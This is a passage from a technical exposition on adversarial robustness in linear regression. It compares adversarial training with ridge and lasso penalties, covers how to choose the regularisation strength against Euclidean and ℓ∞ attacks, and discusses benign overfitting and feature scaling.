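| Budget δ | Adversarial training: prediction | Worst squared error | Ridge, λ = δ²: prediction | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.44 |

At δ = 0.5, the ridge penalty makes the model worse under attack than no penalty, because it creates a residual that the attacker can enlarge. No finite, positive λ gives the best result except at δ = 1. The jump comes from adding the residual and the norm before squaring, whereas ridge squares each before adding them. Separate budgets don't cause the jump, since with one example they are the same as a shared budget.

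Larger data sets have the same two extremes, usually with a gradual transition between them. At one extreme, Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training returns zero weights exactly when

δ ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁

where the norm in the numerator is the one that limits the attacker. To see why, start with zero weights and add a small vector v. The average squared error falls by about (2/n)vᵀXᵀy because the fit improves, but rises by about (2/n)δ‖v‖*‖y‖₁ because the attacker can now move the predictions. If δ is above the threshold, the loss exceeds the gain for every v. At such budgets, no linear model of these features does better on the attacked training data than one that ignores the inputs.

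Ridge does not set all the coefficients to zero at any finite λ, whereas the lasso does once λ reaches 2‖Xᵀy‖_∞/n. Stefansson and colleagues found the corresponding threshold for their family of methods. At h = 2, which gives the square-root lasso, the threshold's denominator is √n‖y‖₂ instead of the ‖y‖₁ used for adversarial training. Because √n‖y‖₂ is usually larger, the square-root lasso sets all the coefficients to zero at a smaller budget. If the outcomes are Gaussian with mean zero, adversarial training needs a budget about 1.25 times as large to do the same.

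The other extreme arises when there are more features than examples and the rows of X are linearly independent. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training then returns the minimum-norm interpolator, with the size of the weights measured in the dual norm, for every positive budget up to

δ̄ = 1/(n‖α‖_∞)

Here α is the vector that maximises αᵀy subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1. Its entry αᵢ is the rate at which the smallest norm of any coefficient vector that fits the data exactly changes with yᵢ.

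The threshold comes from comparing two effects of a small departure from an exact fit. At an exact fit, the attacker causes all the error, which is δ²‖β‖*². If the model misses example i by a small amount c, the norm can fall by c|αᵢ|, which reduces the error by about 2δ²‖β‖*|αᵢ|c. But the attacker can exploit the new residual, which adds about 2δ‖β‖*c/n. The exact fit is therefore best as long as δ|αᵢ| ≤ 1/n for every example. In the one-example case, α = 1, so the threshold is 1, as found above.

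Ridge reaches the minimum-norm interpolator only in the limit as λ goes to zero, and the lasso behaves similarly. In a simulation with 60 examples and 200 uncorrelated Gaussian features, Ribeiro and colleagues found that training error dropped abruptly to zero at δ̄ under adversarial training but declined smoothly under ridge and the lasso. Like adversarial training, the square-root lasso fits the training data exactly over a range of budgets. Stefansson and colleagues showed that this range is at least as wide as the one for adversarial training, and typically wider.

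Training against a small budget therefore does not prevent a model from fitting noise. With more features than examples, the model can reproduce every error in the training outcomes, and the training error then does not reveal the problem. Whether this does harm depends on the data. In the earlier example with ten times as many features as examples, the interpolator was safer under attack than least squares with few features. In the simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues, the threshold δ̄ grew relative to the typical size of an input as they added features. But noise is a reason to prefer a budget above δ̄, even if the expected attacker is weaker.

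### When adversarial training coincides with ridge or the lasso

Between the two extremes, adversarial training sometimes gives exactly the same weights as an ordinary penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues proved this under three conditions: the outcomes are all positive, every feature has mean zero in the training data, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its outcome (‖β‖* at most the smallest ratio yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖). All the residuals are then positive, so their average absolute value is simply their average. Since the features average to zero, so do the predictions, and the average residual is ȳ, the mean outcome. The adversarial training objective becomes

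mean squared error + 2δȳ‖β‖* + δ²‖β‖*²

The cross term normally prevents adversarial training from being a loss plus a penalty. Here it contains the constant ȳ instead of the residuals, so the remaining penalty depends only on ‖β‖*. For ℓ∞ attacks, the solution is a lasso solution for some λ, and for Euclidean attacks it is a ridge solution. No closed formula gives the λ that matches a given δ.

These conditions are restrictive enough to rule out a model with a fitted intercept, because an intercept leaves some residuals positive and others negative. For features distributed symmetrically around zero, Ribeiro and colleagues derive an approximate version of the result without the limits on the outcomes and weights. This helps explain why the methods often look alike in practice.

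Penalties and adversarial training give very similar results on the diabetes data described at the start. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön fitted ridge, ℓ∞ adversarial training and Euclidean adversarial training at 200 strengths each, computed the lasso solutions, and plotted every weight against the strength. The plots for the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training are nearly identical, and both methods set some weights to exactly zero. Ridge and Euclidean adversarial training also agree closely at low strengths. As the strength increases, however, the ridge weights shrink slowly, while under Euclidean adversarial training all ten weights drop to zero near δ = 0.32.

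### Choosing the budget without knowing the noise

Adversarial training has a practical advantage over the lasso when the aim is accuracy on ordinary data. Suppose y = Xβ₀ + ε, where β₀ holds the true weights and ε the noise. Standard theory gives the lasso an error bound if λ exceeds 3‖Xᵀε‖_∞/n. Doubling the noise doubles this value, so choosing λ requires an estimate of the noise level. For ℓ∞ adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues proved a similar bound if δ exceeds

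3‖Xᵀε‖_∞ / ‖ε‖₁

Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the threshold stays the same. For Gaussian noise and features no larger than M in absolute value, a δ proportional to M√(log d / n) is enough, whereas λ must be proportional to Mσ√(log d / n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The square-root lasso was already known to allow a choice of parameter that doesn't depend on σ, and Stefansson and colleagues extended this result to the whole family between the two methods. In their simulations with ten features, the error on the training inputs, measured against the noiseless outcomes, fell in proportion to 1/n at both ends of the family and at two orders in between.

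The property also suggests a simple way to set δ. One can draw Gaussian noise of any size, substitute it for ε in the formula, and make δ proportional to the result. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on the Diverse MAGIC wheat dataset, where the task is to predict a plant trait from genes. The method performed about as well as the lasso with λ chosen by five-fold cross-validation, which requires many more fits.

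They also used these data to compare the best-tuned version of each method. With 1,000 genetic features, the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training predicted the trait clearly better than the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm. As they added features, the three methods' results became similar. With many features, the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm did better than the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. These comparisons measured error on unaltered test data, so they show that adversarial training need not reduce accuracy, but not how well it resists an attack.

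A training budget chosen for accuracy can be too small for defence, because it shrinks as the defender collects more data while the attacker's budget does not. With M = 1 and d = 1,000, the factor √(log d / n) falls from about 0.026 with 10,000 examples to 0.0026 with a million. In experiments that did include an attack on the test data, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the best training budget sometimes differed from the attacker's.

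### Computing the solution with repeated ridge fits

In these experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used a general-purpose convex solver, and they concluded that models with many features, such as genetic ones, needed a faster method. The approach mentioned earlier, a series of weighted ridge fits, relies on an identity that removes the absolute values. For a Euclidean attack,

(|eᵢ| + δ‖β‖₂)² = min over 0 < η < 1 of eᵢ²/η + δ²‖β‖₂²/(1 − η)

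The minimum is at η = |eᵢ|/(|eᵢ| + δ‖β‖₂). For a fixed η, the right side contains only a squared residual and a squared norm, as ridge does. The solver therefore alternates between computing a separate η for each example from the current weights and solving the resulting ridge problem. The objective cannot rise from one round to the next, because each step minimises the same expression over a different set of variables.

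For ℓ∞ attacks, the solver splits the norm into one term per feature in the same way, so each feature gets its own ridge strength. This strength increases as the feature's weight shrinks, which drives some weights towards zero. Stefansson and colleagues extended the method to their family by adding a step that updates the budgets tᵢ. In their tests, it gave almost the same prediction errors as a solver based on a saddle-point formulation, and was faster for larger samples. The gain was greatest for adversarial training and the square-root lasso.

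The identity also shows exactly how Euclidean adversarial training differs from ridge. If no residual is zero, the final weights solve a ridge problem in which example i counts

1 + δ‖β‖₂/|eᵢ|

times, and the strength of the penalty is

δ² + δ × (mean absolute error)/‖β‖₂

The strength depends on the fit, and examples that the model already predicts well get more weight. If δ‖β‖₂ = 0.5, an example with a residual of 2 has a weight of 1.25, and one with a residual of 0.1 has a weight of 6. An example's weight keeps growing as its residual approaches zero, which is how adversarial training comes to fit some or all of the data exactly.

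### Ridge with a strength that changes during training

With Gaussian data, the extra weight on well-predicted examples has a simple overall effect, and adversarial training behaves like ordinary ridge with a moving strength. Sabelli (2026) showed this in July 2026 in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, an analysis of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights a little after each new example. For Euclidean attacks on linear regression with many features, each update pulls the weights, on average, in the same direction as ridge with the strength

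λ_eff = (δ² + 0.8δ√R/‖β‖₂) / (1 + 0.8δ‖β‖₂/√R)

where R is the current standard risk and 0.8 stands for √(2/π). The numerator is the penalty strength from the previous formula, with the mean absolute error of Gaussian residuals filled in. The denominator accounts for the extra weight on well-predicted examples, and it also multiplies the learning rate, the size of each adjustment.

With δ = 0.5, the penalty's strength is about 4.1 when the typical error √R is ten times the norm of the weights, 0.46 when the two are equal, and 0.06 when the error is a tenth of the norm. Training that starts from small weights therefore begins with a strong penalty, which weakens as the fit improves. Ridge with a fixed λ can't reproduce this path, but Sabelli found that ridge with the same changing strength and learning rate follows it closely.

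If the ratio of the norm to the error settles, as it did in Sabelli's simulations, training ends at the ridge solution for the final value of λ_eff. This solution nearly preserves the true weights in directions where the data vary much more than λ_eff, and strongly shrinks them where the data vary much less. Reaching it takes more care than reaching the ordinary least-squares solution. Without noise, some constant learning rates bring the least-squares weights steadily closer to the best ones, but Sabelli proved that no constant rate does this for adversarial training.

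The final strength can be very sensitive to the budget. For uncorrelated features of variance 1, noiseless outcomes and a very small learning rate, λ_eff ends at zero if δ is below 0.80 and grows without limit if δ is above 1.25. Between these values, Sabelli's formula gives a final strength of 0.33 at δ = 0.9, 1 at δ = 1 and 2.7 at δ = 1.1, which shrinks the weights to about 75%, 50% and 27% of their true values. If the outcomes are noisy, there is no lower threshold, so even a very small budget leads to some shrinkage.

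## Setting the ridge strength against Euclidean attacks

Sabelli found that adversarial training on Gaussian data can settle at a ridge solution. A related result, which involves no training procedure, is that with unlimited Gaussian data, the linear model with the lowest adversarial risk against Euclidean attacks is also a ridge model. This is the most favourable setting for ridge as a defence, but the benefit still depends heavily on the data.

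### The most robust linear model

Xing and colleagues proved the result for inputs with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, measuring error against the noiseless value xᵀβ₀. The standard risk is then R = (β − β₀)ᵀΣ(β − β₀), and the Gaussian formula gives the adversarial risk as R + 2cδ‖β‖₂√R + δ²‖β‖₂², where c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. At the minimum the derivative with respect to β is zero:

(1 + cδ‖β‖₂/√R) Σ(β − β₀) + (δ² + cδ√R/‖β‖₂) β = 0

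Dividing by the first bracket and solving for β gives

β = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σβ₀

where λ is the second bracket divided by the first, the same expression as Sabelli's λ_eff. Ridge regression with strength λ approaches these weights as the training set grows. Both R and ‖β‖₂ depend on λ, so the equation needs a numerical solution, and that solution depends on the true weights and the covariance as well as on the budget.

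The derivation fails at β = β₀ and at β = 0, where √R or ‖β‖₂ is zero and has no derivative. Xing and colleagues showed that one of these two points is the best model whenever the budget lies outside a certain range. The true weights are best, and λ is zero, up to

δ = c‖β₀‖₂ / √(β₀ᵀΣ⁻¹β₀)

Zero weights are best from

δ = √(β₀ᵀΣ²β₀) / (c√(β₀ᵀΣβ₀))

### Features with equal variances

For uncorrelated features of variance 1, the two limits are c ≈ 0.80 and 1/c ≈ 1.25, as in Sabelli's simulations. Every ridge solution is then a scaled copy aβ₀ of the true weights, with a = 1/(1 + λ), and its adversarial risk is ‖β₀‖₂² times

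(1 − a)² + 2cδa(1 − a) + δ²a²

Between the limits, this is smallest at a = (1 − cδ)/(1 − 2cδ + δ²). The table gives the best choice at five budgets, with all risks as multiples of ‖β₀‖₂².

| Budget δ | Best λ | Share of the weights kept | Standard risk | Adversarial risk | Adversarial risk with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 75% | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
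| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.7 | 27% | 0.53 | 0.97 | 1.21 |
| 1.5 | infinite | 0% | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |

At δ = 1, halving the weights lowers the adversarial risk by only 10% and creates a standard risk equal to a quarter of the outcome's variance. Always predicting the mean gives a risk of 1 in these units, so the best ridge model is only slightly better than that. Ridge's advantage over the better of the two simple choices, the true weights and zero weights, is largest at this budget.

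The gain is small because the attacker pushes along β₀, the direction that carries all the information about the outcome. Ridge cannot make the model less sensitive in that direction without losing signal. At δ = 1, the attacker can shift the true model's prediction by one standard deviation of the outcome. With many features, this change need not be conspicuous. An input with 10,000 such features has a length of about 100, so a perturbation of length 1 is 1% of it. A fixed budget of 1 also meets Dohmatob and Scetbon's definition of a genuinely small attack, which is one whose budget becomes negligible relative to the average input length as features are added.

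### Features with unequal variances

Ridge does much better when the model has large weights on features that vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 0.01 and true weights of 1 and 3. The second feature contributes only 0.09 of the outcome's variance of 1.09, but it accounts for nine tenths of the squared norm of the weights, and an attacker can change it as easily as the first.

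With δ = 0.3, the true weights have an adversarial risk of 0.9. Ridge with λ = 0.09 reduces the first weight only to 0.92 but cuts the second from 3 to 0.30. The adversarial risk falls to 0.29, while the standard risk rises from zero to 0.08. Multiplying both weights by the same factor can lower the adversarial risk only to 0.87. Shrinkage also helps for budgets from 0.08 to 1.20, a wider range than with equal variances.

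Scetbon and Dohmatob show that uniform scaling can do arbitrarily worse than ridge. In their construction, the variances fall as a power of their rank, the true weights are random and the attack budget is 1/√d, where d is the number of features. As d grows, the adversarial risk of the best linear model, which is a ridge model, goes to zero, while that of the best uniformly scaled model stays above a fixed positive level.

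The value λ = 0.09 in the example is δ². Dohmatob and Scetbon proved that this choice always gives an adversarial risk within a constant factor of the lowest possible. For Gaussian data the factor is at most 1 + c ≈ 1.80, because λ = δ² minimises R + δ²‖β‖₂², and the adversarial risk is always between this sum and 1.80 times it. In the two-feature example the best λ is about 0.087, which is close to δ². With equal variances and δ = 0.5, however, λ = δ² = 0.25 gives an adversarial risk of 0.33, compared with 0.25 for no penalty. δ² is therefore a sensible starting value for a search, but it needs checking before use.

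### Stopping gradient descent early

Gradient descent that starts from zero weights and stops before it converges has almost the same effect as ridge. The weights grow quickly in directions where the data vary a lot and slowly in the others, so an early stop leaves the low-variance directions with small weights. With unlimited data and very small steps, the share of the true weight that the model has learned by time t in a direction of variance v is

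1 − exp(−tv)

Here t is the number of steps times the learning rate, and the loss is half the squared error. Ridge with λ = 1/t keeps a share of tv/(1 + tv). At tv = 1, gradient descent keeps 63% and ridge keeps 50%.

Scetbon and Dohmatob bound the adversarial risk by comparing the two shares. The early-stopped share is never smaller than the ridge share, so early stopping never has the higher standard risk. It is also at most 1.2985 times as large, so the norm of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.2985 times the ridge norm. The adversarial risk of an early-stopped model under a budget δ is therefore no higher than that of the matching ridge model under a budget of 1.2985δ. Raising the budget by this factor multiplies the risk by at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.6862. Since some ridge model is optimal, some stopping time comes within a factor of 1.6862 of the lowest adversarial risk.

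The bound is pessimistic. With equal variances, both methods only scale the true weights, so the best stopping time is exactly optimal. Scetbon and Dohmatob found no visible gap in a simulation with two features of unequal variance. They also show that running gradient descent to convergence can be arbitrarily bad once the budget exceeds the lower limit. These guarantees apply to Euclidean attacks and can fail for other norms.

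### Noise and the price in accuracy

In the equal-variance example, no shrinkage is best for budgets below 0.80, but only because the outcomes contain no noise. If the outcomes have noise of variance σ² and the attacker knows the outcomes, the standard risk of the scaled model aβ₀ is σ² + (1 − a)²‖β₀‖₂². A small amount of shrinkage hardly changes this risk, because (1 − a)² is tiny when a is near 1, but the norm falls in direct proportion to the shrinkage. Some shrinkage therefore lowers the adversarial risk at every positive budget. Without noise, the typical error √R also rises in direct proportion to the shrinkage, and for small budgets this outweighs the gain from the smaller norm.

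Javanmard and colleagues derived the curve of best achievable combinations of standard and adversarial risk for uncorrelated features of variance 1. Every model on this curve is a scaled copy of the true weights, and so a ridge model. They plotted the curve for δ = 0.5 and noise as large as the signal, σ² = ‖β₀‖₂². Their formulas give the following values, again as multiples of ‖β₀‖₂².

| λ | Share of the weights kept | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
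|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.11 | 90% | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.43 | 70% | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| 0.93 | 52% | 1.23 | 1.76 |

Most of the protection comes with little increase in standard risk. Shrinking the weights by the first tenth lowers adversarial risk by 0.11 and raises standard risk by 0.01. Shrinking them from 70% to 52% of their unregularised size lowers adversarial risk by only 0.04 and raises standard risk by 0.14. If ordinary accuracy matters at all, λ should therefore be well below the value that minimises adversarial risk. Above that value, both risks rise.

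With limited data, shrinkage can lower both standard and adversarial risk. Javanmard and colleagues fitted models by adversarial training at a range of training budgets. When there were fewer examples than features, small and moderate budgets also lowered the standard risk, because they reduced the effect of noise in the training data. With ten examples per feature, this benefit almost vanished, and larger budgets quickly raised the standard risk. As the number of examples per feature grew, the results approached the curve for unlimited data.

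Dohmatob and Scetbon give a rule for a user who can accept only a limited loss of accuracy. If λ = δ² keeps the standard risk within the limit, meeting the limit worsens robustness by at most a constant factor. If not, the user lowers λ until the standard risk meets the limit. The resulting model's adversarial risk is within a constant factor of the lowest that any linear model can achieve at that accuracy.

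### Choosing λ from data

The formula for the best λ contains β₀ and Σ, which are unknown in practice. Xing and colleagues propose estimating both by standard methods and plugging the estimates in. If the estimates come from least squares and the sample covariance, the final weights are exactly those of an ordinary ridge fit, so the procedure is a way of computing λ. The resulting adversarial risk approaches the optimum if d log n / n goes to zero, so the method needs many more examples than features. If the true weights are sparse, the lasso can give a better first estimate of β₀. Unlabelled inputs also help by improving the estimate of Σ. For an attacker who knows y, R in the formula must also include the noise variance.

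A more direct method is to choose the λ with the lowest attacked error on held-out data. For each λ on a grid, one fits ridge to the training examples and applies the audit formula to the validation examples. With cross-validation, one averages the result over the folds. Scetbon and Dohmatob also use held-out adversarial risk to tune an estimator for ℓ∞ attacks. The grid should extend well above and below δ², and it should include λ = 0 and the model that predicts the mean, since either can be best. The ridge weights do not depend on δ, so one can reuse the same fits to find the best λ for each budget. A final audit needs a separate test set, because the lowest of many validation errors tends to underestimate the chosen model's error.

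Ordinary cross-validation omits δ, so it tends to choose too small a λ. Let λ_c be the value with the lowest standard risk. Any smaller λ gives a higher standard risk and a larger norm, so with Gaussian data its adversarial risk is also higher. A slightly larger λ reduces the norm but barely changes the standard risk, because the curve is flat at its minimum. The best λ under attack is therefore greater than λ_c, as long as the outcomes are noisy.

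The difference between λ_c and the best ridge strength under attack grows with the size of the training set. For uncorrelated features of variance 1, λ_c is about dσ²/(n‖β₀‖₂²), because shrinkage lowers clean error only by reducing sampling error. In the setting of the last table, with 100 examples per feature, λ_c is about 0.01, whereas the best value under attack is close to 0.93. Ten times as much data would reduce λ_c to 0.001 but hardly change the best value under attack.

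Clean cross-validation is adequate when the attack is small compared with the error caused by limited data. Peng and Yang found this in flexible regression, where the tuning parameter is a bandwidth, the width of the region from which the method draws examples for each prediction. Below a critical attack size, the standard bandwidth still gives the best possible rate of learning, but stronger attacks require a different one. The critical size falls as the data set grows, so a tuning choice that was safe on a small data set may be unsafe on a larger one.

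### Ridge without noise in the training data

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) showed in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that ridge can help even with noiseless training data. They compared ridge with the minimum-norm interpolator in models with more features than examples, uncorrelated Gaussian features and exact outcomes y = xᵀβ₀.

Their attacker may perturb an input only in directions perpendicular to β₀. Such a change leaves the correct answer the same, as an imperceptible change to an image should. The true weights are then immune to attack, and all the exposure comes from weights that point in wrong directions. Let A be the squared error of the fitted weights along β₀, and B the squared length of their component perpendicular to it. The adversarial risk is

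A + (1 + δ²)B + 2cδ√(B(A + B))

while the standard risk is A + B. A larger λ increases A, because it shrinks the useful part of the weights, and reduces B. For the standard risk the two errors count equally, and the best λ is zero. Under attack, B counts for more, so it pays to accept some increase in A.

Their formulas for large n and d give the size of the gain, and they agreed closely with simulations on 1,000 examples. The table uses δ = 0.4 and ‖β₀‖₂ = 1, so a model with zero weights has a risk of 1.

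| Features per example | Best λ under attack | Standard risk, λ → 0 | Standard risk, best λ | Adversarial risk, λ → 0 | Adversarial risk, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 8 | about 70 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

Ridge lowers the adversarial risk in every row, so it can help in principle. But the improvement is modest, and with eight features per example it comes almost entirely from shrinking the predictions towards zero, since the best ridge model is barely better than one with all weights set to zero. Cross-validation on clean data would miss even this gain, because the standard risk is lowest as λ approaches zero. Donhauser and colleagues chose λ using the true risk, which is unknown in practice. The audit formula is an imperfect substitute because it allows attacks in every direction, and restricting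 them to directions perpendicular to β₀ would require knowing β₀.

### Noisy labels and very many features

Noise can make an exact fit far more dangerous than this, even when ordinary test error is low. In some data sets with far more features than examples, the minimum-norm interpolator reproduces all the noise in the training outcomes and still predicts new outcomes almost perfectly, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that when error is measured against the noiseless value, the standard risk of such a fit can go to zero while its adversarial risk under Euclidean attacks goes to infinity.

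Both can happen, for example, with n = 1,000 training examples and noise of variance 1. One feature has variance 1 and a true weight of 1. Another million features each have variance 0.000001 and are unrelated to the outcome. These weak features give every training input a nearly unique pattern, which the model can use to memorise the noise.

These patterns are almost perpendicular for different training inputs, and each has a squared length of about 1. Memorising an error of size ε in one outcome therefore takes weights with a squared length of about ε², and memorising all 1,000 errors takes about 1,000. These weights add only 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 to the standard risk, because the pattern of a new input is nearly perpendicular to them. Sampling error in the weight of the useful feature adds another 0.001, for a total of 0.002. But an attacker with δ = 0.1 can align the perturbation with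 the weights, which shifts the prediction by about 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 3.2. The adversarial risk is then about 10, compared with 0.01 for the true weights.

To state the general result, let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, which are the eigenvalues of Σ, and let bⱼ be the component of β₀ along direction j. The "tail" consists of all the directions after the first k*, where k* is the smallest k for which the sum of the remaining variances is at least a fixed multiple of n times the largest of them. Let T be the sum of the variances in the tail and D = T²/Σ_{j>k*} vⱼ², which measures how many directions the tail effectively has. In the example, k* = 1, T = 1 and D is a million. Overfitting is benign if four quantities go to zero as n grows:

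- k*/n, so that the data determine the leading weights well
- n/D, so that the memorised noise spreads over many directions
- Σ_{j>k*} vⱼbⱼ², the part of the signal in the tail
- (T/n)² Σ_{j≤k*} bⱼ²/vⱼ, the error from shrinkage of the leading weights, which the tail causes by acting like a ridge penalty of strength T/n

Under these conditions the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolator goes to zero. The squared norm of its weights is at least a constant times nσ²/T. If this ratio goes to infinity, the adversarial risk divided by δ² does too, for any positive budget.

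### What the ridge theorem rules out

A penalty suppresses the memorised noise, so the natural question is whether some λ can do this without losing accuracy. Hao and Zhang proved that, under further conditions, the following holds for every λ > 0 and every budget δ > 0 as n grows:

(standard risk at λ) / (‖β₀‖₂² × standard risk at λ = 0) + (adversarial risk at λ) / δ² → ∞

At least one of the two terms must therefore grow without limit. The first contains the ratio of the ridge fit's standard risk to the unpenalised fit's, and the unpenalised fit's risk is already going to zero. Suppose the standard risk falls like 1/n without a penalty and like 1/√n with one. The ratio then grows like √n, which satisfies the theorem even if the adversarial risk stays bounded. The theorem therefore allows a ridge fit that is robust and accurate enough for the purpose, but not one that is robust and also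 improves at the same rate as the unpenalised fit.

The proof considers three ranges of λ. If λ is below T/n, it adds little to the shrinkage that the tail already causes, and the norm still explodes. If λ is above v₁, it shrinks every direction heavily, and the standard risk is at least a constant fraction of the signal's variance. Between these values, a λ large enough to control the norm also removes useful signal if enough of the signal lies in directions of moderate variance.

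The further conditions guarantee this. Besides benign overfitting and nσ²/T → ∞, the theorem needs three things:

- The variances and the true weights decay slowly. Formally, let w be the smallest k for which (Σ_{j>k} vⱼbⱼ²)(Σ_{j>k} vⱼ)/(‖β₀‖₂²v_{k+1}²) is at least n√max(k*/n, n/D). Then w must be smaller than k*.
- Stronger penalties cost much more accuracy. The error that a penalty of strength vᵢ causes is roughly vᵢ² Σ_{j<i} bⱼ²/vⱼ + Σ_{j≥i} vⱼbⱼ². Whenever vᵢ/v_{k*+1} goes to infinity for some i ≤ k*, the ratio of this error to its value at i = k* + 1 must do so too.
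- The noise does not hide the signal. Both σ² Σ_{j>w} vⱼ/(nv_w²) and Σ_{j≤w} σ²/(nvⱼ) must go to zero.

These results hold in a limit that real data sets may be far from reaching. In one of Hao and Zhang's two examples, the variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the noise variance is 1/log n, and the number of features is e raised to the power n^(3/4). Up to a constant, the lower bound on the squared norm is n^(1/4)/log n, which is only 1.1 for 10,000 data points and 36 for a trillion. Even 10,000 data points would require e¹⁰⁰⁰ features. The theorem is more useful for suggesting a mechanism to look for than for predicting how much damage to expect in a given application.

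### When a penalty still works

Hao and Zhang describe three exceptions. One is when the outcomes have no noise. The minimum-norm interpolator is then the projection of β₀ onto the space spanned by the training inputs, so its weight vector cannot be longer than β₀. This is consistent with the real but limited harm that Donhauser and colleagues found in noiseless data.

If the true weights are very small, a larger λ removes little signal. It can then reduce the adversarial risk without noticeably slowing the fall in the standard risk, so the trade-off disappears.

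The most important exception in practice arises when the variances or the true weights fall off quickly. A few leading directions then contain nearly all the signal, and a model can discard the rest, as in the example with a million weak features. Ridge with λ = 0.03 keeps 97% of the useful weight but reduces the squared norm of the memorised noise from 1,000 to about 1. The adversarial risk falls from about 10 to 0.03, and the standard risk stays at about 0.002. The penalty works because λ lies in the wide gap between the variance of the useful feature, 1, and the level of the tail, T/n = 0.001.

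Where the variances decline quickly but without such a gap, one can fit the model to the leading principal directions alone. Hao and Zhang caution that it is not obvious how many directions to keep, because the true variances are usually unknown. The validation error under attack can guide this choice, as it can for λ.

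## Matching the penalty to the attacker's norm

The guarantees for ridge in the last section assume a Euclidean attack. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the prediction by up to δ‖β‖₁, whereas ridge limits ‖β‖₂, which can be smaller by a factor of √d, or 100 when there are 10,000 features. Penalising the dual norm, which for ℓ∞ attacks means using the lasso, often helps a great deal, but the result depends on the units of the features and on how well each feature predicts the outcome.

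### One strong feature or many weak ones

Suppose one feature equals the outcome y, which has variance 1, and each of 10,000 other features equals y/100. A model can then predict y perfectly with a weight of 1 on the strong feature, a weight of 0.01 on every weak one, or any mixture of the two.

Ridge with a tiny λ picks the mixture with the smallest ℓ2 norm, which has a weight of 0.5 on the strong feature and 0.005 on each weak one. The ridge penalty squares each weight, so the 10,000 weights of 0.005 together add only as much to it as the single weight of 0.5. But they add 50 to the ℓ1 norm, for a total of 50.5. An ℓ∞ attacker with δ = 0.01 can therefore move the prediction by 0.505, about half a standard deviation of the outcome.

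The lasso with a tiny λ uses only the strong feature, because predicting y from it takes weights with an ℓ1 norm of 1, compared with 100 for the weak features. The same attack now moves the prediction by 0.01. Adversarial training against this attack gives the same weights.

Increasing λ does not solve this problem for ridge. At strength λ, the ridge prediction is 2y/(2 + λ) and the ℓ1 norm is 101/(2 + λ). Reducing the attacker's shift to 0.01 requires λ = 99, which removes about 98% of the signal. If y is Gaussian, any shrinkage increases ridge's adversarial risk under this attack, so the risk is never below 0.255, compared with 0.0001 for the model that uses only the strong feature.

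Under a Euclidean attack, the order reverses. The ridge weights have an ℓ2 norm of 0.71 and the single weight has a norm of 1, so spreading the weight reduces the attacker's shift by 29%.

### How the ℓ1 norm changes with more features

The ridge solution's ℓ1 norm is 71 times its ℓ2 norm, not far from the maximum of 100. Ratios this high are common when a method spreads weight over many features. Ribeiro and Schön studied the minimum-norm interpolator, the limit of ridge as λ goes to zero, on uncorrelated features of variance 1. In their simulations, the ratio was close to its upper limit of √d. They conjecture that it is about 0.8√d when noise is low.

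Extra features can then make a model much safer against one attack but only slightly safer against another. For 100 training examples, true weights with an ℓ2 norm of 1 and noise of variance 1, their formula implies that the interpolator's ℓ2 norm falls from about 1.2 with 200 features to 0.14 with 10,000. If the ℓ1 norm is about 0.8√d times the ℓ2 norm here too, it falls only from about 14 to 11.

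Ribeiro and Schön also tested penalties on data where extra features improve ordinary predictions. A few hidden variables, plus some noise, determine the outcome, and each observed feature is a noisy mixture of these variables. A model with more features can therefore infer the hidden variables more precisely. The training set had 100 examples, and they divided every feature by √d, where d is the number of features, to keep the typical length of an input constant as d increased.

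Under ridge, the ℓ1 norm of the weights grew with the number of features at every regularisation strength tested. Euclidean adversarial training behaved similarly for small budgets, but gave zero weights once the budget was large enough. With the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training, the ℓ1 norm eventually fell to zero as the number of features grew, and their adversarial risk under an ℓ∞ attack with δ = 0.01 did not keep rising.

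This is good evidence that ridge does not control exposure to ℓ∞ attacks. It is weaker evidence for the lasso, because a model with zero weights resists attacks only because it ignores its inputs. Dividing the features by √d lowers the λ at which the lasso sets all weights to zero, so any fixed λ eventually exceeds this threshold as d grows.

### The effect of scaling the inputs

Dividing the features by √d also explains much of the damage under ridge. A fixed δ is then equivalent to a budget of δ√d in the original units, so the attacker becomes stronger with every added feature. In a companion simulation, Ribeiro and Schön fitted the minimum-norm interpolator to 200 examples with 20 hidden variables and attacked it with δ = 0.1. When they divided the features by √d, the ℓ∞ adversarial risk grew linearly with the number of features. When they divided by √(log d), which keeps the largest feature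 of a typical input at about the same size, the risk stayed roughly constant. The Euclidean adversarial risk fell under both scalings.

Several influential examples of fragile linear models, including the one by Goodfellow and colleagues, use an ℓ∞ attack but set its budget relative to the Euclidean length of the input. Whether adding features makes a model fragile therefore depends partly on how the budget changes with the number of features, d.

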